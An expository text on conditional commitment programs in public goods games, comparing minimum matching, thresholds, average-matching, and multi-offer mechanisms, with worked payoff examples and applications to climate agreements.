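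*Fault tolerance in large games* finds that large games are often naturally fault-tolerant. For example, in a public goods game without programs, with 1,000 players and a pool that doubles contributions, each of the others loses only 0.002 when one player withholds a unit. Under the unanimity program, each of them loses 1.0. The program makes every player pivotal, so the loss from one fault is as large as the threatened loss that deters free riding.

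### Tolerance in repeated games

When people interact repeatedly, a group can tolerate some past defections by each member. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, study a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player has a record that counts her defections, though it occasionally also rises by mistake after she cooperates. Two players cooperate if both records are below a limit K, and otherwise both defect.

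If the limit on defections is too low, errors eventually push almost everyone who lives long enough over it. If it is too high, a player with a clean record can defect many times before losing good standing. For the limit to work, a player one defection short of it must also be willing to defect against a partner with a bad record, even though doing so ends her own good standing.

Let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a defector, on a scale where mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1. Clark and colleagues find that, when lives are long and errors rare, this strategy can sustain cooperation if g is less than l/(1 + l), but not if g is greater. When cooperation can be sustained, l/(1 + l) is also the highest share of the population that can be in good standing. For example, this share is about 71% when g = 0.5 and l = 2.5.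 Howard's payoffs, where g and l are both 1, do not meet the condition.

Clark and colleagues extend the model to public goods games in which random groups meet each period and players contribute only if everyone in the group has a good record. Cooperation then requires each contribution to be worth considerably more when others contribute too, which is never the case in the linear game. Contributing in that game costs a player 0.6 now, whatever the others do, and affects her record the same way in every group. So if she strictly prefers to contribute in one group, she prefers to contribute in all of them, including groups whose members have bad records. A bad record then has no consequences, so nobody has a reason to keep a good one.

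A different good could meet the condition. If five contributions are again worth 2.0 to each player, but the first is worth only 0.21, the fifth would have to be worth more than about 0.85 by the formula of Clark and colleagues.

In the repeated game, nothing commits players to punishing a defector, so each act of punishment has to be in the punisher's interest at the time. Threshold programs avoid this difficulty because the players are already committed when somebody defects.

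## What happens when programs match the lowest contribution?

When players can contribute any part of their unit, a minimum-matching program copies the lowest contribution among the other players. Anyone who contributes less than the others therefore lowers their contributions to her level.

Suppose four of the five players submit this program and the fifth fixes her contribution at c. None of the four programs will contribute more than c, because each counts her among the others. If all four contribute exactly c, every condition holds, so a coordinator who carries out the greatest fixed point has everyone contribute c. With n players and a marginal return of m, her payoff is

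1 − c + mnc = 1 + (mn − 1)c.

With m = 0.4, the player's payoff is 1 + c. Each tenth of a unit she withholds saves her 0.1 but lowers her benefit from the good by 0.2, because the others reduce their contributions too. If they kept contributing as before, her benefit would fall by only 0.04. Since mn is above 1, she does best by choosing c = 1.

Free riding no longer benefits a player, but the players still have to reach the same high contribution. If all five submit the minimum-matching program, every common contribution from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and a search that starts at 0 stays there. Players may also want to cap what their programs contribute. Everyone then contributes the lowest cap at the greatest fixed point. Raising a cap increases everyone's contribution if it is the only lowest cap, and otherwise changes nothing. A cap of 1 is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is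 never worse than another cap, whatever the other players choose. But five caps of 0 are still an equilibrium, because one player who raises her cap alone has no effect.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, study negotiations in which each participant proposes a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal binds everyone. A participant who raises the lowest proposal by one unit pays one more unit and gains her marginal return times the number of participants. Weitzman (2014), in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help*, makes a similar argument for a single carbon price. A higher price costs each country more, but it also makes all the other countries cut emissions, which Weitzman calls a "countervailing force" against free riding.

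### Ignoring the lowest contributor

Minimum matching is the k = n − 1 case of a broader rule, "contribute the highest level that at least k others also reach." A program following this rule matches the k-th highest contribution among the others. If the others contribute 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.5, it contributes 1 when k is 1 or 2, 0.8 when k = 3, and 0.5 when k = 4. When contributions are all-or-nothing, the rule is the threshold program with the same k.

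A group worried about one faulty player might choose k = 3, which ignores the lowest of the four other contributions. But if all five submit this program, one of them can switch to a fixed contribution of c while the others go on contributing 1 each, because each still has three others contributing 1. Her payoff is 2.6 − 0.6c, so she does best to contribute nothing. If a second player then fixes her own contribution at c, the remaining three programs match it, because it is the second-lowest. Her payoff is 1 + 0.6c, so she does best to contribute everything. The rule therefore allows one free rider, as a quorum of four does.

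Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, proposed a moral rule of this kind to explain why people give to lifeboat services and other public goods. If everyone else in a group makes some level of effort, a member must do the same, unless she would prefer the whole group to do less. In Croson's formula for this rule, in *Theories of Commitment, Altruism and Reciprocity*, a player matches the lowest contribution among the others, capped at the level she would most like everyone to contribute.

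However, Sugden counts any set of people as a group, so if a few people refuse to contribute, the rest are still obliged to. In the five-player game, contributing is worthwhile for each contributor if at least three players do it. A player therefore must contribute as much as the second-highest contribution among the others, which is the rule with k = 2. If players choose their programs out of self-interest, two of the five can free-ride under this rule. Sugden avoids this problem by assuming that everybody accepts the obligation.

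Ignoring the lowest proposals is harmless if everyone must contribute the resulting amount. In the experiment reported in *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration*, the median proposal became mandatory for the whole group, so anyone who proposed less still had to pay the median. A k-th-highest program, however, controls only its own player's contribution, so the players it ignores can still contribute less.

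### When only the lowest contribution counts

In a weakest-link game, the value of the good depends on the lowest contribution alone. An example is a joint project in which the worst component holds back the whole product. A player's payoff is

1 − xᵢ + λ · (the lowest contribution),

where λ is above 1. If λ = 2 and everyone contributes c, each player gets 1 + c, the same as under minimum matching in the linear game with five players and m = 0.4.

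The two games create different incentives. Suppose the other four players have already contributed 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and nobody uses a program. In the weakest-link game, a player who contributes 0.5 gets 1.5, while one who contributes nothing gets 1.0. Contributing more than 0.5 would lower her payoff, so matching the minimum is her best reply. In the linear game, she gets 2.02 by contributing 0.5 and 2.32 by contributing nothing, so matching the minimum raises her payoff only if the other players' contributions depend on hers.

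Programs still help in the weakest-link game, because a minimum-matching program keeps a player from contributing 1 when somebody else contributes nothing, which would leave her with 0. Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *The impact of burden sharing rules*, note the same advantage for negotiated minimums. A player loses by contributing more than the weakest link, but not by proposing a minimum higher than the one that takes effect.

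A small reward for undercutting can destroy cooperation even when the players' interests are almost the same. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example with two AI agents whose joint service is only as good as the worse of their two parts. Each agent chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 and cares about the quality of the service, but also gets a bonus for choosing the lower level. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 alone gets 10. The same incentive exists at lower levels, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each. If the other agent ran a minimum-matching program, dropping to 6 would bring both down to 6, and each would get 8.

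### Gudmundsson and Hougaard's four theorems

Gudmundsson and Hougaard ask which monotone rules suit weakest-link and linear public goods games. In their model, each player contributes a whole number of steps from 0 to H. The examples below divide the unit into tenths, so H = 10.

A rule is norm-proof if, whatever rule the others share, using it is at least as good for a player as adopting theirs. A monotone rule is norm-proof exactly when it copies the others whenever they all contribute the same amount and otherwise stays between their lowest and highest contributions. A rule is payoff-consistent if it responds the same way to any two lists of the others' contributions that are equally good for its player whatever she contributes.

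Theorem 5.1 states that minimum matching is the only rule that is both norm-proof and payoff-consistent in weakest-link games. In these games, contributions of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.5 are worth the same to a player as four contributions of 0.5. A norm-proof rule responds to four contributions of 0.5 with 0.5, so a rule that is also payoff-consistent must respond to 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.5 with 0.5 too.

Theorem 5.2 gives a stronger result for high-risk weakest-link games, in which λ is below H/(H − 1), or about 1.11 if contributions are made in tenths. In such a game, a player who contributes everything while someone else is one step short does worse than if nobody had contributed. Minimum matching is then the only rule that is weakly dominant when the others use monotone rules.

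Outside this range, another rule can do better than minimum matching. Suppose there are two players, λ = 2, and the second player's program contributes 0.9 if the first player contributes 1 and nothing otherwise. The first player gets 1.8 if she always contributes 1, but only 1.0 with minimum matching, because the only outcome consistent with both programs is that neither player contributes. If λ were 1.1, always contributing 1 would give her 0.99, less than with minimum matching.

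By Theorem 5.3, the monotone rules with both properties in the linear game depend only on the others' average contribution and round it up or down. For example, contributions of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.5 average 0.825, as do three contributions of 0.8 and one of 0.9. The rule must contribute 0.8 if everyone else contributes 0.8, and 0.9 if everyone else contributes 0.9. Since it is monotone, it contributes 0.8 or 0.9 when three others contribute 0.8 and one contributes 0.9. It contributes the same amount in the first case because the average is the same.

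Minimum matching contributes 0.5 in response to the first list and 0.8 in response to the second, so it is norm-proof but not payoff-consistent in the linear game. This is a weak reason to reject it, because the two lists are equally good for a player only if the others' contributions stay fixed, and in a program game they can respond to hers. Responding to the lowest contribution also allows a program to deter an individual free rider.

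Theorem 5.4 extends the earlier all-or-nothing result about which safe rule is best for the group's total payoff. In high-risk public goods games, where m is between 1/n and H/(nH − 1), the best safe rule is to round the average down. But this range is narrow. With five players and contributions in tenths, it runs from 0.2 to about 0.204.

With m = 0.4, a player can safely contribute up to two thirds of what the others contribute in total. Under the safe rule that maximises the total payoff, she therefore contributes her whole unit once the others contribute at least 1.5 in total. As with all-or-nothing contributions, this encourages free riding.

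### Why round the average down?

Suppose all five players match the average rounded up to the next tenth, and one of them switches to a fixed contribution of 0.7. The others each see an average of 0.925, round it up and keep contributing 1. She gets 2.18 instead of 2.0, and no other contribution would get her more. At 0.6, for example, the others drop to 0.9 and she gets 2.08.

If the other four round down, their contributions fall to 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.7. She ends up with 1.7, the same as under minimum matching. Unlike rounding up, rounding down is also safe for every marginal return. If the others contribute 0.1 in total, a program that rounds up contributes 0.1 and leaves its player with 0.98. Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend rounding down for both reasons. They add that it leaves a player no worse off than the average, though she would do better by free riding on people who contribute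 unconditionally.

The next table compares five rules when one or two players fix their contributions and everyone else uses the rule. It shows what each remaining player contributes at the greatest fixed point.

| Fixed contributions | Minimum | Third-highest (k = 3) | Exact average | Average rounded down | Average rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
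| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Programs that contribute the exact average of the other players' contributions fully match a lone deviator. If she contributes c and the other four contribute t each, then t = (3t + c)/4, which gives t = c. If two players deviate and contribute a and b, the other three each contribute t = (2t + a + b)/4, which gives t = (a + b)/2, the average of the deviators' contributions. In the last row of the table, the defector gets 2.0, as much as under full contribution, while the player who contributes 1 gets only 1.0.

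If d players fix their contributions, the rest contribute the average of those d amounts. When one of the d players withholds one unit, the group's total falls by n/d units and her own benefit falls by mn/d, so she gains by free riding if d is greater than mn. In the five-player game, mn = 2. With two unconditional contributors and two programs that match the average, the fifth player gets about 2.33 by defecting. If those two programs match the minimum instead, both stop contributing and she gets 1.8, so minimum matching deters defection better in a mixed group.

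### When one player sets the level for everyone

The lowest contribution may come from a fault rather than an attempt to exploit the other players. If one faulty program is stuck at 0.1, all five players contribute 0.1 and get 1.1 each. Matching the average instead of the minimum doesn't help when the other four programs all respond, because their contributions still fall to 0.1.

Larger groups are more likely to contain someone with very little to give. Suppose each player can spare a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The average player can spare half a unit, but the expected lowest amount is 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.17 in a group of five and 0.02 in a group of 50.

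Now suppose one player has only 0.2 units and the other four have 1 each. Under minimum matching, everyone contributes 0.2. The poor player ends up with 0.4 and the others with 1.2. If they all contributed everything, each would get 1.68.

A player who places little value on the good can keep the whole group's contributions low, even if she is rich. With a marginal return of mᵢ, she benefits from a higher common level only if mᵢn is above 1. In the earlier example with marginal returns of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, player E gets back only 0.5 for each unit she contributes, even when everyone else contributes one too, so she prefers a common level of zero and can impose it on the other four.

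A player may also want some of the good, but less than the others do. Schmidt and Ockenfels studied groups of four in which two players gained nothing more once the total passed 300, while the other two kept gaining up to 340. The first two prefer a common minimum of 75 and the others prefer 85, so theory predicts 75, which in this case is also the best level for the group. However, theory predicts zero if only two players take part and one has a marginal return of 0.4, because two times 0.4 is less than 1. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that among 192 countries some will always be unwilling, so a rule that follows the lowest proposal would block cooperation.

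### Matching shares instead of amounts

One fix is to match the lowest share of endowment that anyone contributes. Sugden mentions tithing and the idea that military allies should spend equal shares of national income on defence. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* (Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt, 2014) calls equal contributions relative to endowment the "fair-share" rule.

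In the group with one poor player, everyone would now prefer a share of 100% and get 1.68. But a higher common share benefits a player only if her endowment is less than m times the group's total wealth. Suppose one player has 4 units and the other four have 1 each. The limit is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, which is less than the rich player's 4 units, so she prefers a share of zero. If the programs matched amounts, she would want everyone to contribute 1, which would give her 5 instead of 4. Matching shares therefore prevents the poorest player from holding down everyone's contributions, but it may allow the richest player to do so.

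Matching the lowest share of wealth contributed also rewards players for hiding wealth. If a player with 1 unit claims to have 0.5 and contributes all of that, she appears to contribute 100% of her wealth. The others then contribute everything they have, and she gets 2.3. If the programs matched amounts instead, the others would also contribute only 0.5, and she would get 1.5.

### Allowing for different valuations

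Kesternich and colleagues consider groups of four with 20 tokens each. Two players have a marginal return of 0.7 and two have 0.3. Apart from a single minimum for everyone, they consider a separate minimum for each type and a rule that divides the cost so that everyone gains equally. For players who care only about their own payoffs, the predictions are as follows:

| Rule | Contribution with return 0.7 | Contribution with return 0.3 | Payoff with return 0.7 | Payoff with return 0.3 |
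|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minimum for all | 20 | 20 | 56 | 24 |
| A minimum for each type | 20 | 0 | 28 | 32 |
| Equal gains | 20 | 2.2 | 31.1 | 31.1 |

With separate minimums, the two players with low returns set theirs to zero and free ride on the other two. Under the equal-gains rule, a player with a high return pays 45% of the total cost and one with a low return pays 5%. Both types therefore want a larger total until those with high returns have nothing left to contribute. But if players can misstate how much they value the good, a player with a high return can claim a low one, which cuts her share of the cost to 15% and raises her payoff from 31.1 to 40.

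Applied to players A to E, the equal-gains formula gives E a share of −10%, which is a payment from the others.

### Exempting players and setting a floor

If the group knows that E will not contribute, the other four programs can exempt her by name and match the lowest contribution among themselves. A, B, C and D then all prefer full contribution. Exempting E by name gives them no opening to free ride, unlike the rule that ignores whoever contributes least. Schmidt and Ockenfels, following the economist William Nordhaus, suggest something similar for climate policy. A few large economies would agree on a carbon price first and later draw in other countries with border taxes and financial support.

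When all five players have a marginal return of 0.4, an exempted player gets 2.6, so each player has a reason to appear poor or indifferent before the group draws up its list of exemptions. The group can exempt at most two players, since it needs three contributors. It can't name a faulty program in advance, and if it exempts players after their programs fail, a player can gain by faking a failure.

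A program can also set a floor on its own contribution. Suppose each program contributes the lowest amount among the others, but never less than 0.6. If one program fails and contributes nothing, the other four players still get 1.36 each, instead of the 1.0 they would get without the floor. A player who defects on purpose gets 1.96, slightly less than the 2.0 she would get by contributing. A floor above 0.625 would make defecting profitable.

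Once one program has failed, however, the floor lets a second player stop contributing without lowering the other three players' contributions. This raises her payoff from 1.36 to 1.72. The floor is also unsafe, because a player whose program contributes 0.6 when only one other does the same gets 0.88.

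## How do continuous contribution levels change the set of equilibria?

Minimum matching makes everyone contribute the same amount. If players can instead offer different amounts, there are equilibria with almost any division of the contributions, and with totals far below what would be best for all members of the group.

### Offers with an amount and a total

Reischmann extends the quorum to offers such as "I give a if the total reaches b", written (a, b). The total includes the player's own contribution, so when everyone offers a whole unit, (1, 3) is the same as a quorum of three. A player who sends (0, 0) never contributes.

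A player gives the amount she named if her condition holds, and otherwise nothing. The coordinator picks the highest total at which every contributor's condition holds. Only one set of contributions can reach that total. If two different sets tied for it, each player could instead give the larger of her two amounts. The total would then be higher and the conditions would still hold, so neither original set could have had the highest total.

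Reischmann's Theorem 4.1 gives the same condition as in the all-or-nothing game: an outcome is a Nash equilibrium outcome if and only if no player strictly prefers the baseline to it. To prove the "if" part, take such an outcome, in which player i gives xᵢ and the total is T. Let every player send (xᵢ, T). No player can then gain by sending something else:

- If she offers less than xᵢ, the total falls short of T and the others give nothing. She gets at most 1, which she does not prefer.
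- If she offers xᵢ or more with a condition that holds, the others give what they gave before, and she pays at least as much as before.
- If she sets a condition that fails, she gives nothing. Unless xᵢ was already 0, the total falls short of T, the others stop too, and she gets 1.

The "only if" part works as in the all-or-nothing game, with (0, 0) in place of a quorum of n + 1.

In the linear game, a player gets 1 − xᵢ + mT, and this is at least 1 exactly when

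xᵢ ≤ mT.

An outcome is therefore an equilibrium outcome if nobody gives more than the share m of the total. In the group of five with a marginal return of 0.4, this limit is 40%, so any positive total needs at least three contributors, as in the all-or-nothing game. Their contributions can now be of any size within that limit.

In Reischmann's example, the players contribute (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The total is 1.5, so the limit is 0.6, and every player is below it. Each player gets 0.6 from the good, which leaves the first with 1.1 and the last with 1.5. The first player contributes five times as much as the last for the same benefit, but if she offers less than 0.5, everyone else stops contributing.

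A partial contribution can also support contributors who would otherwise be too few. Two players cannot each give a whole unit on their own, because each would get back 0.8, less than they gave. If a third player adds half a unit, the first two get back exactly 1.0 each, and (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) is an equilibrium outcome.

If each player can contribute any amount from 0 to 1, the 17 all-or-nothing equilibrium outcomes become part of a continuum that covers about 80% of all possible outcomes, compared with 17 of 32 before. (Reischmann assumes a smallest unit of 0.01, so the number is finite but still very large.) The set also extends down to zero, because reducing every contribution by the same proportion keeps the shares the same and so preserves the equilibrium. For example, three players who give 0.01 each are in equilibrium, and each gains 0.002 over the baseline.

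### Most of the new equilibria are wasteful

With continuous contribution levels, an equilibrium with positive contributions can be Pareto inefficient, whereas in the all-or-nothing game every equilibrium outcome except zero contribution is Pareto efficient. For example, if all five players double their contributions from the equilibrium (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), everyone's gain over the baseline also doubles.

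In the group of five, an outcome is Pareto efficient exactly when at least three players give their whole unit. If three or more players have something left, each of them can add the same small amount and get back at least 1.2 times what she adds, and the other players gain too. If only two have something left and both add the same amount, each gets back only 0.8 times what she adds, so both lose. Cutting contributions does not help everyone either, because each unit withdrawn reduces the group's total return by 2.0 and adds only 1.0 to what players keep.

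One efficient outcome is (1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). Contributions total 4, so the first three players get 1.6 each and the other two get 2.1. If the last two also gave everything, the group's total payoff would rise from 9 to 10, but their payoffs would fall to 2.0.

### Why one offer per player is not enough

Reischmann asks which outcomes would last if a group used the mechanism repeatedly. He assumes that a player switches only to messages that leave her no worse off if the others keep theirs, and that are unexploitable in the same sense as a quorum. He calls this process unexploitable better response dynamics. Its long-run outcomes are those in sets of messages that the process never leaves once it enters them.

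With one offer each, a group can get stuck. Suppose all five players send (0.1, 0.5). Each gives 0.1 and gets 1.1, although full contribution would give each of them 2.0. One player considers a different offer:

- She could offer (1, 5). The others offer only 0.1 each, so her condition fails and she gives nothing. The total drops to 0.4, the others stop, and she gets 1.0.
- She could offer (1, 1.4). Her condition holds, but she pays ten times as much as the others and gets 0.56.
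- She could offer less than 0.1. The others stop, and she gets at most 1.0.
- She could keep the amount and relax the condition, for example to (0.1, 0.3). Nothing changes at first. But if the others then switch to (0.05, 0.3), she still gives 0.1 and gets only 1.02.

The first three offers make her worse off immediately, and others could exploit the fourth. That leaves only the message she already sends, so nobody ever switches. Excluding the fourth offer is cautious, since the others would also lose by switching to 0.05.

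Reischmann's remedy lets each player send two offers. The coordinator can use either one, and again picks the highest total that fits. A player can now send (0.1, 0.5) together with (1, 5). If she is the only one to do so, the first offer still applies and everyone gets 1.1. Once all five players send both offers, the total rises to 5 and everyone gets 2.0. She never risks giving 1 while the others give 0.1, because the second offer applies only if the total reaches 5.

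After the jump, a player's old offer would let the group fall back to 0.1 each while she still contributes. An unexploitable player therefore replaces it and sends (1, 5) twice.

The second offer does not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes, because only one of a player's offers applies at a time. But it does change the long-run outcomes, which by Theorem 4.4 are exactly the Pareto efficient outcomes that make everyone who values the good strictly better off than the baseline. In these outcomes, three players in the group of five give everything and the other two give any amount.

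For instance, the process stops at (1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). Player 4 could add the offer (1, 5) without immediate effect. But if player 5 added it too, both would get 2.0 instead of 2.1, so the offer is exploitable and neither makes it. The theorem rules out waste but does not determine how the players divide the contributions.

*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, by Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, developed the two-offer rule further. Oechssler has since called its subtitle, "the general case", overoptimistic because the paper covers only linear games. His newer version applies to any game in which contributions help the other players and some outcome is better than a known equilibrium for everyone who cares what the others do. A contribution can also combine several actions, such as cutting emissions and paying into a fund.

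In this version, the coordinator picks at random among the outcomes that fit one offer from every player. If there are none, it carries out the known equilibrium. It then rewrites both of each player's offers to match the chosen outcome and shows the players only the rewritten offers. This removes old, lower offers, so the group does not return to them. Oechssler proves that all long-run outcomes are Pareto efficient. His proof assumes that players expect the others to stand by the rewritten offers, an assumption he calls crucial.

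### Slopes instead of steps

Under an offer of the form (a, b), the player gives either a or nothing, but a program can also respond gradually. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) draws the same distinction between commitments to a matching rate and commitments to a discrete quantity.

If the others respond gradually, the deterrence requirement from the all-or-nothing game applies to every small cut, not just to a complete withdrawal. To deter a player's cut, the others must together cut their contributions by at least 1/m − 1 times as much, where m is the marginal return. With a marginal return of 0.4, they must cut 1.5 times as much as the player does.

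Each program has to do less than this figure suggests, because the programs also respond to one another. Suppose that each of the other four gives s less for every unit that the rest of the group withdraws. If one player cuts by a small amount ε, each of the four cuts by an amount y, where y = s(ε + 3y). This gives

y = sε / (1 − 3s).

The four cuts add up to at least 1.5ε when s is at least 3/17, or about 0.18. When s is 1/3 or more, each cut leads to further cuts until contributions reach zero, so a steep slope has the same effect as a step. Matching the exact average corresponds to s = 1/4, which lies between these two values.

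A program with s = 0.2 contributes 0.2 plus a fifth of what the others give in total. If all five players submit it, everyone gives 1. The next table compares this program with steps and with minimum matching when one player reduces what she is willing to give. In the step case, the other four submit (1, 5), and she gives only if the others do too.

| Most she will give | Steps: everyone's payoff | Minimum matching: everyone's payoff | Slope of 0.2: each of the others | Slope of 0.2: her payoff |
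|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.80 |

In the second row, her payoff under the slope is 1.998, so she still loses slightly. An error of 0.01 halves each player's payoff under the steps but barely reduces it under either gradual rule.

The players could make the steps tolerate a shortfall of 0.1 by sending (1, 4.9), but any of them could then create that shortfall on purpose. A player who offers only 0.9 gets 2.06 while the others get 1.96. If two players do this, the total is 4.8 and everybody stops contributing. This is a smaller version of the problem with the lower quorum, because one player can keep whatever margin of error the group allows. Steps are stable only if the total exactly equals what the contributors require, whereas a slope needs no allowance for error.

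Another advantage of the slope of 0.2 is that full contribution is the only fixed point, so the group cannot get stuck at zero even if the coordinator searches from the bottom. This is because each program contributes its first 0.2 unconditionally. That also makes the program unsafe, since its player gets 0.88 if nobody else contributes.

It also does not deter a second defector. After one player has stopped contributing, only three programs are left to respond to her, and for each unit she withholds they withdraw a total of one unit, less than the 1.5 needed to deter her. She gets 1.4 by defecting and 1.3 by continuing to contribute. A steeper slope would deter her, but it would also increase the loss from the first fault.

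### Diminishing returns and the core

So far every unit has been worth 0.4 to each player, however many units came before it. For many goods, the first units are worth the most. Suppose each of the first two units is worth 0.6 to every player in the group of five, and each further unit is worth only 0.21. The group still gains from every unit, because 5 × 0.21 is 1.05, which is more than 1.

Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 give everything and the other two give nothing. The contributors get 1.41 each and the free riders 2.41. This is an equilibrium outcome, since everyone does better than the baseline, and it is Pareto efficient. But the three contributors could agree to give only two thirds of a unit each. The total would drop to 2, but the valuable units would remain, and each of the three would get about 1.53. They would lose no contributions from the free riders, who were already giving nothing.

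An outcome is in the core if no group of players can agree on contributions from its own members that make them all better off when everyone outside the group gives nothing. *A Network Approach to Public Goods* (2021) uses the same definition, on the grounds that giving nothing is the outsiders' best reply, and shows that Lindahl outcomes are in the core.

In the example, the outcome is in the core only if the two free riders contribute something. If they contribute 0.3 each, the first three players each get 1.536, slightly more than they could get on their own, and have no reason to cut back. The two who contribute less each get 2.236.

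In the linear game, the core imposes no restriction beyond efficiency. If a group cuts back on its own, its members' benefits fall in proportion to the total. The member whose contribution falls by the smallest percentage loses at least that percentage of her benefit, so she cannot gain if she was at least as well off as at the baseline. The core of the original five-player game therefore consists of all outcomes in which at least three players give everything.

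Reischmann's Theorem 5.5 covers any good whose value never falls as total contributions rise. For these goods, the long-run outcomes of the two-offer mechanism are the core outcomes that no group could leave without making at least one member strictly worse off, if any exist. Players who get nothing from the good may be indifferent. Reischmann also shows that arbitrarily small payments can guarantee that such an outcome exists by breaking ties between outcomes.

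The theorem predicts where the group ends up, but in the proof, a group at a wasteful or unfair outcome may have to stop contributing entirely before it gets there. In the example, the three contributors can each add an offer to give two thirds if the total reaches 2. This changes nothing at first, because the coordinator still picks the higher total of 3. But if one contributor later sends only the new offer while another sends only the old one, neither offer's condition can be met, and all contributions stop. From zero, the group can move to an outcome in the core.

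### Conditional commitment functions

*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) describes a mechanism in which each player can submit any monotone rule, called a conditional commitment function, that sets the most they are bound to give for each combination of the others' contributions. The mechanism then selects the greatest fixed point, which is the largest contributions that stay within everyone's limits.

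As under Reischmann's rules, an outcome is a Nash equilibrium outcome exactly when no player prefers the baseline to it. But players who can talk to each other may also change their functions together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, a concept from Robert Aumann, no group of players can make a joint change that benefits every member. Heitzig states in Theorem 2 that the strong equilibrium outcomes of the mechanism are exactly the core outcomes.

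Step functions are enough to sustain any core outcome against deviations by groups. Suppose each player promises her part of the outcome if every other player gives at least their own part, and a group then submits different functions. If all its members still give at least their parts, the outsiders give what they gave before, and the members have paid as much or more. If any member gives less, every outsider gives nothing, and by the definition of the core, the group cannot make all its members better off without outside contributions.

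If an outcome is outside the core, some group could do better alone, and its members can submit steps that depend only on one another. They then get at least what they would get alone, and more if any outsider still contributes, so the original outcome is not a strong equilibrium outcome.

Players can also use functions that follow their indifference curves, offering as much as they can while still getting a target payoff. With a target of 2.0 in the linear five-player game, a player gives two thirds of a unit less for each unit the others withdraw. Because this rate is above one third, a small cut by anyone brings all contributions down to zero.

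The theorem does not guarantee that the core is nonempty. Heitzig proves that it is nonempty when each further unit is worth at least as much to every player as the one before, whatever the costs. This result does not cover diminishing returns, but Reischmann's argument about small payments does when each unit contributed costs the same.

Conditional commitments can link different actions by different players. Heitzig reconstructs the package deal of the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn from eight commitments, two of them unconditional. The other six form a circle. The United States would decontrol its oil price if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany raised its growth, and Germany would raise its growth if Britain cut tariffs. Britain's commitment depended on Japan, Japan's on Canada, and Canada's on the United States. Each government had to check only one other country, but if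 any of the six had withdrawn, all the conditional commitments would have been undone.

### Rising costs

Rising costs can also make people contribute too much. In an example from Heitzig and colleagues, two countries each choose a share μ of their emissions to cut, and country i gets

0.64 − 0.3μᵢ² + 0.18(μ₁ + μ₂).

The first cuts cost little, so each country makes some without any commitment. At a cut of μ, one more unit costs the country 0.6μ and brings it 0.18, so it stops at μ = 0.3. The other country also gains 0.18 from that unit, so the best level for both together is μ = 0.6, where the cost of one more unit equals their combined gain of 0.36.

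| Country 1 cuts | Country 2 cuts | Payoff of country 1 | Payoff of country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.694 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.721 | 0.721 |

Each of the two countries can promise to cut 0.6 if the average reaches 0.6. If one deviates, the other goes back to cutting 0.3, and the deviating country gets 0.721 instead of 0.748. It loses 0.027, the same amount it would have gained if the other had kept cutting 0.6.

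With suitable promises, any common level from 0.3 to 0.9 is a Nash equilibrium outcome. Above 0.6 both countries cut too much, but if either reduced its cut alone, the other would go back to 0.3. These outcomes are not strong equilibria, because the two countries would both gain by reducing their promises together. Of the common levels, only 0.6 is in the core. The core also contains unequal cuts, such as 0.55 and 0.66, which give the countries payoffs of about 0.767 and 0.727 respectively.

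Unlike in the linear game, the response needed to deter a small cut rises with the contribution level, because the last units are the most expensive. At a common level of 0.5, a country gains nothing from a small cut if the other cuts by two thirds as much. At 0.6, the other must cut by the same amount. Each country therefore prefers 0.6 to any other level if the other always matches its level exactly.

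When countries differ, they may be unable to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. Heitzig gives an example with three countries in which the one with the least to gain from climate protection can also cut emissions most cheaply. That country must cut the most to achieve the highest total, which leaves it with a payoff of 0, compared with 5.5 without an agreement. Heitzig notes that this outcome is not in the core but writes that an ordinary Nash equilibrium could sustain it. That claim conflicts with his Theorem 1, because the country can secure 5.5 by promising nothing. It would therefore agree to this outcome only if the others paid it.

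### A proposal for climate policy

Heitzig and colleagues propose that countries write conditional commitment functions into national law. A parliament would pass a bill containing its own offer, which would become binding without a treaty once enough other countries had passed matching bills. They describe the resulting equilibria as program equilibria in which the programs are these commitment functions.

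In one example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D then each offer to cut 8 if the world total reaches 30. All the conditions hold, so the four countries must cut 34 gigatonnes a year between them.

The total is 4 above what B, C and D require, so D could undercut the others by offering 4 instead of 8, and they would still have to cut as much as before. If B, C and D required 34, none of the four could reduce its offer without releasing the others from their commitments.

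Another reason Heitzig and colleagues recommend smooth functions is that if a country goes into recession or finds that cutting emissions costs more than it expected, it can amend its own law and the other countries' obligations adjust automatically. With step functions, the same amendment could cancel every commitment until the other parliaments voted again.

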